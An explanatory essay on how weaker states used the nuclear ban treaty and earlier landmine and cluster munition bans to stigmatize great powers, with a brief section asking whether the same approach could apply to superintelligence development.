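# How Weaker States Used the Nuclear Ban Treaty to Stigmatize Great Powers, and Whether It Could Work for Superintelligence

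## Stigma, norms and the unequal nuclear order

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW, or ban treaty) forbids its parties to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. At the United Nations in New York on 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for it and one voted against. The nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) all boycotted the negotiations, as did most of their allies. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so the vote eliminated no warheads. Still, diplomats cheered when the treaty was adopted, and some jumped up and down behind their desks, as Egeland recounts in *The Road to Prohibition* (2017).

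According to *The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (Sauer and Reveraert, 2018), the treaty's main purpose was to strengthen the norm against nuclear weapons and stigmatize the states that keep them, which supporters hoped would start a debate within the democratic ones. A norm here is a shared expectation about how states of a given kind should behave. Beatrice Fihn, who then led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), the coalition of organisations behind the treaty, reasoned that governments care about their image and that owning a weapon most of the world finds unacceptable would damage it.

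Powerful groups usually stigmatize weaker ones, as when majorities stigmatize minorities or the healthy stigmatize the sick. The ban treaty's strategy was difficult because it required the reverse. Small and middle states with no nuclear weapons, and mostly with little military power, set out to stigmatize the most heavily armed governments on earth.

### What a stigma is

"Stigma" is a Greek word that originally meant a mark cut or burned into the skin. The sociologist Erving Goffman gave it its modern academic sense in 1963, defining it as an "attribute that is deeply discrediting" and that reduces its bearer in other people's eyes from a whole person to a tainted one. Goffman insisted that an attribute discredits a person by clashing with what a particular audience expects. The ancient Maya, for example, admired crossed eyes and used devices to make their babies' eyes cross (Link and Phelan,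 *Conceptualizing Stigma*, 2001).

Link and Phelan's article reviews the research since Goffman and divides stigma into four components, starting with labelling. People overlook most of the differences between one another, such as the colour of their cars, and single out a few. Link and Phelan prefer "label" to "mark" because other people attach a label, and it may be false, as it was for women whose neighbours called them witches.

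Stereotyping then ties the label to bad characteristics. In a 1987 experiment, Link and colleagues had people read about a person who was randomly labeled either a former mental patient or a former back-pain patient. Readers who believed that mental patients are dangerous wanted to keep their distance from the person labeled a former mental patient, but that belief made no difference when the person was labeled a former back-pain patient.

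Separation means that labelled people are seen as a different kind of people, "them" rather than "us". For example, we say that a person *has* cancer but *is* a schizophrenic. The last component is status loss and the discrimination that follows from it. The labelled person moves down the social hierarchy and ends up with worse work, housing or medical care. This can happen without anyone intending it. If a stigmatized illness attracts less research money, everyone who falls ill with it is worse off, even if their doctors treat them kindly.

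Link and Phelan then add the condition that matters most for the ban treaty: "it takes power to stigmatize". They imagine patients in a psychiatric programme who label some of the staff "pill pushers", think of them as cold and arrogant, avoid them and joke about them. All the components of stigma are present on a small scale, yet the staff do not become a stigmatized group, because the patients lack the power to disadvantage them. Without this condition, Link and Phelan point out, lawyers, politicians and Wall Street investors would also count as stigmatized.

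Link and Phelan turn the condition into four questions. Can the would-be stigmatizers get their label widely recognised? Can they get the wider culture to accept the stereotype behind it? Can they maintain the separation? And do they control access to things the target needs, such as jobs and housing? For a small state in the patients' place, the answers look unfavourable, especially to the last question. Ireland or Costa Rica can call nuclear deterrence barbaric, but neither can shut the United States out of world trade or France out of the Security Council. However, Link and Phelan treat stigma as a matter of degree, so a weak or partial one is still possible.

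### Stigma between states

Scholars of international relations first used the idea to explain pressure from strong states. Ayşe Zarakol's *After Defeat* (2010) follows Turkey, Japan and Russia, which entered a society of states whose Western members regarded them as backward, a view their own elites came to half-believe. After losing to the West, each country remade itself: Turkey on a secular European model, Japan by giving up militarism, and Russia through the upheavals that followed the Soviet collapse. According to the book, none of them ever quite shed its outsider status. Convincing a government that a norm is right also does not guarantee that it will comply. Zarakol's later article *What made the modern world hang together* (2014) argues that a government may inwardly accept a norm and still refuse to follow it because it is so conscious of whose norm it is.

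Adler-Nissen (2014), in *Stigma Management in International Relations*, turned these histories into a general theory. Following Goffman, she calls states that try to impose a stigma an "audience of normals", whether or not they succeed. A label alone is not a full stigma, which also involves status loss and discrimination. The Corruption Perceptions Index, for example, labels countries without fully stigmatizing them, even though its public rankings affect how much aid they get.

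A target may avoid, reject, reverse, evade or accept a stigma, depending largely on how far it shares the standards behind the accusation and on its resources. A government feels shame only if it sees itself as falling short of something it believes in. West Germany, which wanted a place in the Western community, gradually accepted the judgement on its Nazi past, while Cuba's government, which had standards of its own, took pride in American hostility. A poor state recovering from war may have little choice but to conform, while very powerful states, Adler-Nissen writes, may feel they can ignore shaming altogether.

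That second point weighs heavily against the ban treaty, but her Cuban case is more encouraging for weaker states, because it shows that even the strongest state needed other states' agreement to stigmatize another. The United States spent decades trying to isolate Cuba and could not persuade its closest allies to join in. In 2009 the UN General Assembly condemned the American embargo by 187 votes to 3, for the eighteenth year running. Adler-Nissen concludes that Washington had made itself the transgressor, although the embargo remained in place after all eighteen votes.

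### Strength, power and numbers

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt offers a possible reply to Link and Phelan's condition. In *Reflections on Violence*, she complains that political scientists treat power, strength, force, authority and violence as synonyms because they assume that the only serious question is who rules whom. Violence, she wrote in *On Violence* (1969), is unlike the others because it always needs implements. Strength belongs to a single person or thing, independently of others, while power is the ability to act in concert and belongs only to a group.

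By these definitions, a nuclear arsenal gives a state strength. Sauer and Reveraert argue that the states without arsenals always had potential power because they outnumbered the nuclear states, but had never used their numbers strategically. For decades they had sponsored non-binding resolutions in the General Assembly and settled for promises of future disarmament. Arendt's explanation for such situations was that a well-organised few can rule a badly organised many, and that a majority that merely looks on is in effect helping the minority.

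Weaker states that are numerous and organised can plausibly spread a label, write it into law and repeat it until it is hard to avoid, which partly answers Link and Phelan's first three questions. The fourth is about control over things the target needs, and redefining power does not give weaker states those resources. Arendt's distinction gives a reason to think the attempt was not absurd, but it cannot show that 122 votes were enough.

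### Two classes of state

The ban treaty's supporters wanted to upset an order that dates from the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT counts as nuclear-weapon states only those that had carried out a nuclear test explosion before January 1967, which were the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. All other parties promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, the five agreed not to transfer their weapons, and Article VI committed every party to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith, though it set no deadline.

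The traditional view was that the five held their weapons on a "temporary trust", a phrase Egeland quotes from the scholar William Walker in *The Ideology of Nuclear Order* (2021). Egeland is more critical, noting that the five were all empires or major powers, while many of the colonies and indigenous communities that supplied the uranium or suffered the worst of the testing ended up in the lower class. The arrangement has lasted. The world's stock of warheads has fallen far below its 1986 peak, but when Egeland wrote, all nine nuclear-armed states were modernising their remaining weapons.

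Multilateral diplomacy had little to do with the reductions. Egeland notes in the earlier study that no warhead has ever been dismantled as a direct result of multilateral negotiations, although the meetings and bodies devoted to the subject kept multiplying. He finds bursts of growth in 1975–1978, 1991–1999 and 2013–2017, and traces each to states without nuclear weapons that refused to accept permanent legal inferiority. The first two bursts helped to preserve the hierarchy, because each new forum made it easier to live with. The ban treaty was different because it applies the same prohibition to every state and so denies the hierarchy in law. If that is right, the diplomats behind their desks were celebrating a real change of legal rank, whether or not it affected any missiles.

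Under the NPT, how nuclear weapons affect a state's standing depends on which state has them. North Korea's bomb marks it as an outlaw, while France's has symbolised independence and great-power standing since de Gaulle. Sauer and Reveraert observe that the NPT stigmatised states that broke the treaty or stayed outside it, and that the stigma was for spreading the weapons, not for failing to give them up. The five recognised possessors, which also hold the Security Council vetoes, formed an exclusive club instead. Boris Johnson, as mayor of London in 2015, defended Britain's Trident missiles on grounds of status, arguing that without them the country would become "a kind of military capon".

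This also explains a disagreement over whether to speak of stigmatizing nuclear weapons or the states that own them. Most writers speak of stigmatizing the weapons, and a senior representative of a nuclear-armed state told a closed seminar in Brussels that this wording was preferable. Sauer and Reveraert find the preference understandable but the idea hollow, because a weapon has no reputation to lose and stigma is meant to change what the weapon's owner does.

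They caution that the disapproval of most other states does not yet amount to a stigma as long as the possessors themselves regard their weapons as prestigious. Advocates reply that the standard is already partly shared, because in 2010 the NPT's parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states, jointly expressed "deep concern" about the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons. But that concern was about the weapons' *use*, and a government can sincerely share it while still ordering new submarines to carry them.

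### The taboo on use

A strong norm exists against using nuclear weapons, and its history is the best precedent the ban treaty's supporters have. In the 1950s senior American officials expected the bomb to become an ordinary weapon. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept its use as soon as people could get hold of it. Instead, a taboo developed against using nuclear weapons first, as Tannenwald shows in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005). By taboo she means the belief that such use is wrong and unthinkable, as distinct from the fact that nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945.

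Realists, who explain world politics by power and interest, would say that the restraint came from prudence or suited the nuclear powers. Tannenwald replies that a tentative taboo emerged before the superpowers reached their strategic stalemate in the 1960s, so fear of retaliation cannot fully explain it. She adds that American governments resisted the taboo because it threatened their freedom to rely on the weapons. Much of the push for it came from a worldwide protest movement, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons. Her evidence mainly concerns the United States, and she does not claim that every nuclear-armed state has absorbed the taboo equally. Still, the taboo is a case in which weaker parties helped create a security norm that the strongest state did not want.

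The norm does not forbid possession, however. Tannenwald contrasts it with the Hindu taboo on eating beef, since the nuclear taboo lets some states acquire the forbidden weapons and openly prepare to use them. The norm was not law either. The World Court advised in 1996 that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but could not decide whether this applied to a state whose survival was at stake.

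Extending the taboo from use to possession is hard because people can oppose using nuclear weapons and still support keeping them. Believers in deterrence hold that the weapons exist so that no one will ever use them. They can find nuclear war abhorrent and see that as a reason to keep the arsenal. The taboo on use was easier for the nuclear powers to follow because they already had many other reasons not to use the weapons. To follow a taboo on possession, they would have to give up what they believe protects them, and their rank with it.

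### Superintelligence and the same question of rank

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability across nearly all kinds of thinking. Existing systems surpass people at some tasks but perform poorly at others, so superintelligence remains a goal. The few companies closest to it are nearly all American or Chinese. In the United States, OpenAI and Meta say they aim to build it, and Google and Anthropic build comparable systems. In China, the head of Alibaba has announced the same aim, and other firms such as DeepSeek work at or near the frontier.

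For governments, having such a company at home already carries some of the prestige that Britain and France sought from the bomb. Most other states, including rich ones, can expect to be customers. But no treaty like the NPT has made this division formal. No cut-off date separates permitted builders from forbidden ones, and the states without leading developers have not promised to abstain in return for anything. Whether building superintelligence will count as an achievement or an offence is therefore less settled than it was for nuclear weapons by 2017, when five states had been recognised as nuclear powers for almost half a century.

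## Bans on landmines and cluster munitions written without the great powers, 1996–2010

Before the nuclear ban treaty, smaller states had tried to outlaw other weapons over the objections of larger ones, and by August 2010 two such treaties were in force. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans antipersonnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 bans bombs, rockets and shells that open in the air and scatter dozens or hundreds of small explosives, some of which fail to go off and lie in the ground for years. Of the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, Britain and France have joined both treaties, while the United States, Russia and China have joined neither.

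### Leaving the consensus forum

Governments first negotiated on landmines in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. In May 1996 they agreed on a protocol that regulated mines without banning them. For example, antipersonnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery had to be able to destroy or deactivate themselves.

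Canada thought this was far too little. In October 1996 it hosted a conference of sympathetic governments in Ottawa, and on the last day its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them to return in December 1997 to sign a complete ban. No treaty text existed yet, and he had not warned the other delegations. Austria wrote the drafts, and a core group that included Norway, Mexico and South Africa steered the talks. At the final round, in Oslo, a two-thirds majority could adopt the text, so no state had a veto, though the delegates never needed to vote. The United States asked for changes, including an exception for the Korean peninsula, and gave up when the others refused. In December, 122 states signed the treaty.

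The pressure for a ban came largely from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of organisations that had cleared mines, fitted artificial limbs or documented the injuries. The campaign brought survivors into the conference rooms, which changed who counted as an expert. Generals could explain how a minefield helps a defending army, but they could say less about what it does to a village ten years after the army has left. When the campaign won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize, Tun Channareth, a Cambodian who had lost both legs to a mine, accepted the medal on its behalf.

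Norway repeated the procedure with cluster munitions. In November 2006, a few months after Israel fired large numbers of them into southern Lebanon, the CCW's members again failed to agree to negotiate a ban. Norway invited willing governments to Oslo, and in February 2007, 46 of them promised to finish a treaty by the end of 2008. In May 2008, 107 states adopted it in Dublin. Survivors again took part, and still do. The Cluster Munition Coalition (2026) quotes one of them, Phongsavath Manitong, who lost an arm and his sight at 16 while walking home from school in Laos, decades after the bombing there stopped.

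Parties to the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions promise "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon. Such a simple rule suits a campaign of stigma because violations are easy to recognize. Violations of the 1996 landmine protocol are harder to identify, since an observer has to know how a state's mines are built. The 2008 convention includes one concession to American allies, which allows parties to join military operations alongside states that still use cluster munitions. It does not exempt the parties themselves from the ban on use, and states that wanted such an exemption did not join.

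### Why a treaty might affect states that reject it

In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2015), Adam Bower argues that a treaty can influence powerful states that never join it. He picked landmines as a hard case because the states outside the treaty include those with the largest armies. He reasons that a treaty belongs to a wider society of states, with habits and expectations as well as laws, and that every government has to deal with that society whether or not it has signed. Once most members treat a weapon as exceptional, a government that uses it has to explain itself, and some will find it easier to stop using it.

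The argument therefore predicts that outsiders will change both what they do and how they defend it. Considine (2019), in *Contests of legitimacy and value*, finds Bower's case strong on both counts. Armies had regarded landmines as ordinary equipment, but the treaty gave them what Bower calls a "special status". He does not claim that the change is complete. According to an E-International Relations review of the later book version of *Norms Without the Great Powers*, he warns that some outsiders try to get around the ban by appealing to other legal agreements with narrower rules.

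### The American record

American conduct fits the argument best. The United States refused to join the Ottawa Convention, saying it still needed mines in Korea, yet for more than two decades it behaved much like a member. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that it used antipersonnel mines in only one isolated incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, made no new ones, and spent more on humanitarian demining than any other country.

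The treaty cannot explain all of this restraint, because the United States stopped exporting the mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed. A later step is better evidence of the treaty's influence. On 27 June 2014, the final day of the convention's review conference in Mozambique, the Obama administration banned production and announced that it was looking for a way to join eventually, Just Security reported. The timing suggests that the administration cared what the treaty's members thought.

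After that, US policy depended on who was president. Obama also ruled out using the mines anywhere except Korea, but in January 2020 the first Trump administration allowed both production and use again, as the Stimson Center recounts. Joe Biden restored most of the limits in 2022. In late 2024, however, he sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine as a "limited exception", ending the export moratorium after 32 years. The Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's yearly survey, judged that the transfer undermined the stigma.

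On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, who heads what is now the Department of War, issued a memorandum that lifted the geographic limits on mines and let regional commanders approve their use. But the Department of War (2025) still renounces "persistent" mines, meaning those that cannot destroy and deactivate themselves, and requires every activated mine to be built to self-destruct within 30 days. The memorandum also mentions several times the need to limit harm to non-combatants, which was already an aim of the Department of Defense's looser 2020 policy.

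Even the most permissive American policy in years came with a humanitarian defence, as Bower would predict. But that defence relied on a distinction between persistent and non-persistent mines that comes from the CCW's 1996 protocol, while the Ottawa Convention bans both kinds. Washington was answering the humanitarian complaint under the weaker rules it had accepted, and Bower had warned about this way around the ban.

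The American record on cluster munitions is similar but shorter. Weeks after the Dublin conference, the Pentagon announced that from 2019 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their explosives unexploded. It dropped that deadline in 2017. The United States later began supplying cluster munitions for the war in Ukraine. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2025) lists at least seven transfers between July 2023 and October 2024. In September 2025 the Pentagon signed a three-year contract for new ones from Israel, whose last known manufacturer had supposedly stopped making them by 2020. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to move almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey to Ukraine. One of the companies involved was from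 Bulgaria, which is a party to the ban.

American diplomacy changed too. The UN General Assembly has voted every year since 2015 on a resolution supporting the cluster munitions convention, and the United States first voted against it in December 2025. Only Russia did the same. The resolution still passed with 138 votes, 25 of them from states outside the convention, so the norm evidently influences some states that have not joined.

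### Russia and China

Russia's conduct gives Bower's argument much less support. The Landmine Monitor reports extensive Russian use of antipersonnel mines, and Russia is one of four states outside the treaty that still appear to be producing them. Russia has fired cluster munitions in Ukraine since 2022, both from old stocks and in new models, and in 2025 it also used some made in North Korea. Ukraine uses cluster munitions as well. The Cluster Munition Coalition counted at least 927 people killed or injured by them in Ukraine in 2025, out of 1,063 worldwide.

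China's position is less clear. It is not among the Monitor's four apparent mine producers (India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea), and it did not vote against the cluster munitions resolution in 2025. But the same coalition found evidence of new Chinese production of cluster munitions. China has fought no major war since the treaties came into force, so its restraint in using either weapon has hardly been tested.

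The record is far better among members. There are no confirmed cases of a party to the cluster munitions convention using, making or transferring the weapons since joining. Forty-two parties have destroyed their declared stocks, which held 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million small explosives. In these states the treaty got rid of weapons, which is more than stigma alone was supposed to do. According to the review paper that the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) prepared for its September conference in Laos, the global norm has grown stronger, but accessions have slowed, use and production continue, and one member has left.

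### The withdrawals on Russia's border

That member was Lithuania, the first state to leave the cluster munitions convention. Five states then left the Ottawa Convention, which requires six months' notice.

| State | Treaty | Notice given | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Ottawa Convention | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
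| Finland | Ottawa Convention | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Ottawa Convention | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five border Russia, and all five cited the change in their security since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 (UN News, 2025). Lithuania had argued, in the case of cluster munitions, that a country preparing to defend itself should not rule out a weapon its likely attacker was using. In March 2025 ministers from the three Baltic states and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention to give their armed forces more freedom of choice, which was Latvia's main argument. Estonia stressed regional solidarity. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said his country faced no immediate military threat but had to prepare for a more dangerous region. Their plans for mines differed. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to manufacture them again,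 and Poland wanted them for the fortifications it is building along its eastern border. Estonia said it had no current plans to acquire any.

Ukraine, which could not legally leave in the middle of a war, declared in July 2025 that it was "suspending" the convention instead. The other parties replied that the treaty does not allow suspension.

The landmine treaty's remaining members were gentler with the states that left. At their meeting in Geneva in December 2025, they expressed "regret" and called the exits a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. At least 47 countries had condemned Lithuania's earlier exit from the cluster munitions treaty, but Lithuania still went on to leave the landmine treaty.

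This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that stigma can restrain powerful states. The five states that left had accepted the norm, followed it for years and belonged to the community whose disapproval was supposed to matter, yet they decided that the mines were worth that disapproval. They did give notice, follow the procedure and explain themselves in public, which governments do not usually do before buying ordinary weapons such as rifles. The damage has also stayed local so far. Lebanon has since joined, and MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) puts the membership at 162, against 166 before the exits. But the norm held best where armies did not expect to need mines, which is discouraging for a campaign against nuclear weapons, the weapons their owners think they need most.

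### What ICAN's founders borrowed

None of these setbacks was visible when ICAN started work in 2007. In 2005 a conference to review the NPT had ended without agreement, and Ronald McCoy, a Malaysian obstetrician active in International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, had suggested copying the landmine campaign. According to Sauer and Reveraert, his group founded ICAN with the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom and Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament.

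The founders copied the landmine campaign's broad coalition and its habit of talking about injuries where governments talked about strategy, but they did not at first copy its short, simple ban. As Considine describes, campaigners had wanted a comprehensive nuclear weapons convention, a detailed agreement for dismantling the arsenals that would have required the nuclear-armed states to take part. They moved to a plain prohibition that other states could write alone only in the years before the 2017 treaty. By then, veterans of the landmine and cluster munitions campaigns had joined the humanitarian initiative, the effort from about 2010 to judge nuclear weapons by their effects on people.

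The nuclear campaign's choice of forum also followed the earlier model, except that its supporters went to the UN General Assembly, whereas Canada and Norway had set up their own conferences outside the UN. Krasno and Szeli point out in *Banning the Bomb* (2021) that the Assembly gave the campaign's supporters a majority vote that no great power could veto.

Landmines were cheap, common and marginal to the strategy of any great power, yet the United States still would not give up its minefields in Korea for a treaty. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, are central to their owners' defence planning and part of their claim to status. Many of the states that banned mines and cluster munitions had stocks to destroy, so they could lead by example. The states that later voted for the nuclear ban had no warheads to give up, which made their sacrifice smaller and their criticism easier to dismiss.

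Considine adds a difficulty that the landmine campaign did not face. People had mostly thought of mines as ordinary weapons, so campaigners could change that view by showing what mines did. Most people already considered nuclear weapons horrifying, but a set of institutions, above all the NPT, protected the states that owned them by treating their possession as legitimate. The ban's supporters belonged to the NPT and did not want to destroy it. Considine therefore expected the main fight to be over the new treaty's legitimacy, and she doubted that its supporters were ready to challenge the NPT as hard as their own logic required.

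## From humanitarian conferences to a negotiating mandate, 2010–2016

The humanitarian initiative grew out of informal lunches in 2009 and 2010 among people who had worked together on the cluster munitions ban. *The Diplomacy of Resistance* (Ritchie and Egeland 2018) reports that some of them had concluded that they first had to change how diplomats talked about nuclear weapons. They thought disarmament talks did not need another technical proposal, because no proposal would get far as long as governments regarded the weapons as legitimate or even prestigious.

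At the NPT's five-yearly review conference in May 2010, Austria, Mexico, Norway and Switzerland led a successful push for a sentence in the final document about the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons. A government that wanted to hold a conference on what nuclear weapons do to people could now say that it was following up a text the nuclear powers had accepted.

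States had few other options in the existing forums. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva was the only standing forum for negotiating disarmament treaties. Its 65 member states decided by consensus, and it had done no substantive work since the test-ban talks of the mid-1990s. Norway's ambassador in Geneva told Egeland that many officials felt they had given away their leverage by agreeing in 1995 to extend the NPT indefinitely.

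In autumn 2012 Austria, Mexico and Norway asked the General Assembly to set up a disarmament working group outside the Geneva conference. The nuclear powers had talked a group of states out of a similar plan in 2005. This time Britain, France and the United States said they saw "little value" in the idea and Russia called it "unacceptable", but the Assembly approved it by 133 votes to 4, with 35 abstentions. When the group met in 2013, Ireland and Switzerland proposed that states without nuclear weapons take "actions directed at further stigmatizing nuclear weapons". Norway had also invited every interested government to a humanitarian conference in Oslo.

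### What the conferences showed

| Conference | Date | States attending | Recognised nuclear powers attending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo, Norway | March 2013 | 128 | None |
| Nayarit, Mexico | February 2014 | 146 | None |
| Vienna, Austria | December 2014 | 158 | United States, United Kingdom |

At these conferences, scientists, doctors and relief agencies did much of the talking usually done by strategists. They described what follows a nuclear explosion. Blast and fire would destroy the centre of a city, including many of the hospitals the injured would need. Fallout would hamper rescuers and could drift across borders. In a larger war, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the climate, and harvests would fail in countries that had no part in the fighting. Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, concluded in Oslo that it was unlikely any state or international body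 could help the victims adequately.

The conferences also dealt with accidents. ICAN circulated the record of mishaps and close calls at all three, according to the campaign's own account, Just Security's *How We Persuaded 122 Countries to Ban Nuclear Weapons* (2017). Austria's *Vienna Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2014), the official report, lists unauthorised use among the topics, along with migration, food security and the economy. Accidents weaken the case for deterrence, because the threat of retaliation restrains an enemy who weighs the consequences but can't prevent a component from failing or an operator from misreading a radar screen.

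Little of this was new. Egeland points out that the General Assembly had declared the use of nuclear weapons contrary to "the laws of humanity" in 1961, and that diplomats had debated nuclear winter in the 1980s. What was new was how deliberately the organisers used the material. Thomas Nash, one of the campaign's strategists, recalled telling himself and his colleagues to "keep saying it, keep saying it."

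As with landmines, the evidence changed which question came first and who was qualified to answer it. Any government can ask what fallout would do to its farms, whether or not it has nuclear weapons. When Eide closed the Oslo conference, he argued that it was "equally legitimate for nuclear and non-nuclear states alike" to care about the issue. The evidence did not refute deterrence, whose believers already agreed that nuclear war would be horrific.

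The evidence was also hard to contradict without sounding callous. Britain's representative, Susan le Jeune d'Allegeershecque, agreed in *UK intervention at the Vienna Conference* (2014) that using nuclear weapons could have devastating humanitarian consequences.

The five recognised nuclear powers had jointly boycotted Oslo, calling it a "distraction". They seem to have hoped that a disarmament process without them would look pointless, but the boycott persuaded many governments that the nuclear powers did not take them seriously. Fihn told Egeland that the boycott was "the best thing that could happen", and everyone he interviewed agreed that it had strengthened the movement. Most of them supported the movement, but a diplomat from a close American ally gave much the same account.

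Mexico took a harder line than Norway. The United States reportedly asked it to adjust the Nayarit agenda so that American officials could attend, and Mexico refused. Juan Gómez Robledo, the Mexican deputy foreign minister who chaired the conference, declared at its end that the discussions should lead to new norms "through a legally binding instrument". Australia, Canada and Germany continued to take part but called any new treaty premature. All three were umbrella states, which have no nuclear weapons of their own but rely on an ally's for defence.

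### How ICAN assigned the blame

By then ICAN had dropped the comprehensive convention, a model of which Costa Rica had submitted to the United Nations in 1997, and was campaigning openly for a ban. *The TPNW enters into force* (de Champchesnel, 2021), a study critical of the campaign, says the change became public in 2013.

Bolton and Minor (2016), in *The Discursive Turn Arrives in Turtle Bay*, describe the campaign as borrowing "self-consciously" from critical theories of international relations, which hold that the way people talk about a weapon affects what governments can do with it. Matthew Bolton, an academic who joined in ICAN's lobbying at the UN, admits that he is not a neutral observer. In an article for E-International Relations, he explains the strategy using the anthropologist Mary Douglas's argument that people call a thing dirty because it is out of place in their system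 of classification, not because it is dirty in itself.

Bolton argues that official talk about nuclear weapons had made them seem clean as long as the right governments held them. The stigma fell instead on "rogue" states and terrorists who might acquire the bomb, and even on survivors of nuclear testing, whom other people often shunned. ICAN tried to shift it back to the possessors and their allies. Its activists insisted that there were no safe hands for nuclear weapons, including American and French ones. They accused diplomats of having "blood on their hands" and called the umbrella states "weasels" so often that Bolton heard diplomats from those countries use the name for themselves. In Adler-Nissen's terms, the diplomats' use of the name sounds more like reversing a stigma than accepting one.

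The campaigners also had to be careful about how terrible they made nuclear weapons sound, because the weapons' prestige came partly from the terror they inspired. One campaigner told Bolton that the bomb should appear as "not a magic Other, but a really bad Other". ICAN therefore described nuclear weapons as outdated, dangerous and immoral machines.

At earlier disarmament meetings, survivors had usually described their suffering while other people discussed policy. ICAN wanted survivors to do both. When a diplomat from an umbrella state complained that ICAN was "politicizing" the testimony of the hibakusha, the Japanese term for survivors of the atomic bombings, its activists answered that survivors were entitled to be political. Speakers at the 2017 treaty negotiations included Setsuko Thurlow, who had survived the bombing of Hiroshima, and Sue Coleman, who grew up near a British test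 site in South Australia. Coleman described what the tests had done to Aboriginal people and to the animals and plants around them.

This strategy explains why the organisers preferred a ban that the nuclear powers would not join to a weaker text that they would. The nuclear powers would have signed only a text that still allowed deterrence, as the NPT already did. A treaty that the other states wrote alone could declare nuclear weapons unacceptable for everyone. Ritchie and Egeland write that the nuclear powers' expected refusal was "precisely the point", because the treaty was meant to announce its members' rejection of the existing order. Holding to this clear position narrowed the campaign somewhat. Ritchie and Egeland note that it typically excluded civil society groups that doubted the ban.

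### Vienna and the Humanitarian Pledge

The United States and Britain ended their boycott by attending the Vienna conference in December 2014, but the American delegation quickly lost most of the credit for doing so. Its first statement came directly after testimony from a woman with several cancers, which Egeland, who was in the room, attributes to nuclear testing. The statement repeated President Obama's commitment to a world without nuclear weapons, but the audience shook their heads and murmured. The next day Richard Lennane, who ran a small disarmament group called Wildfire, professed his "admiration" for such an "insensitive, ill-timed, inappropriate and diplomatically inept" intervention. IPS's *Nuclear States Face Barrage of Criticism in Vienna* (2014) reported that sarcastic laughter followed.

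Delegates at diplomatic meetings rarely laugh at a superpower. But the United States lost nothing it needed because of the laughter, much like the staff whom psychiatric patients joke about in Link and Phelan's example.

Austria closed the conference with a pledge in its own name. It called on the NPT's parties to "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons" and promised to work with others to "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" them. Campaigners described the gap as the lack of a treaty banning nuclear weapons, when treaties already banned biological and chemical ones. The pledge did not say what should fill the gap, so a government could endorse it before deciding whether to support a ban treaty.

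The Latin American and Caribbean states endorsed the pledge as a bloc in January 2015. That May, as support grew, it became the Humanitarian Pledge, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Third Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons, Vienna 2014* (2014). Well over 100 states had signed up by the end of the year.

### From the pledge to draft L.41

In a 2014 paper, the New Agenda Coalition, a disarmament alliance that included Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and South Africa, set out four options for a new treaty: a full disarmament convention, a simple ban, a framework agreement that states could add to later, or a mixture. Later versions in effect reduced these to two, a treaty that needed the nuclear powers to take part and one that did not. Because the nuclear powers refused, only the second remained possible.

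The 2015 NPT review conference failed when the United States, Britain and Canada blocked the final document over plans for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The failure helped the ban's supporters, some of whom had privately hoped for it. Several had reportedly prepared statements to block the document themselves because they found its language on disarmament too weak.

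That autumn Austria and Mexico led a proposal for a second working group, this time on the legal measures needed for a world without nuclear weapons. The General Assembly approved it by 138 votes to 12, with 34 abstentions. The group met in Geneva in February, May and August 2016. All the nuclear-armed states stayed away, so the umbrella states had to defend deterrence on their own. They did so while insisting that they too wanted disarmament, a combination Mexico's ambassador called "quite frankly insulting". The umbrella states were heavily outnumbered, and in August the group recommended that negotiations on a ban begin in 2017.

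In October Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa turned the recommendation into a draft resolution, known as L.41. It proposed talks on a binding treaty that would ban nuclear weapons as a step towards eliminating them. Fifty-seven states eventually sponsored it. Despite American pressure on NATO allies to vote no, the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions.

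### Who led, and why others followed

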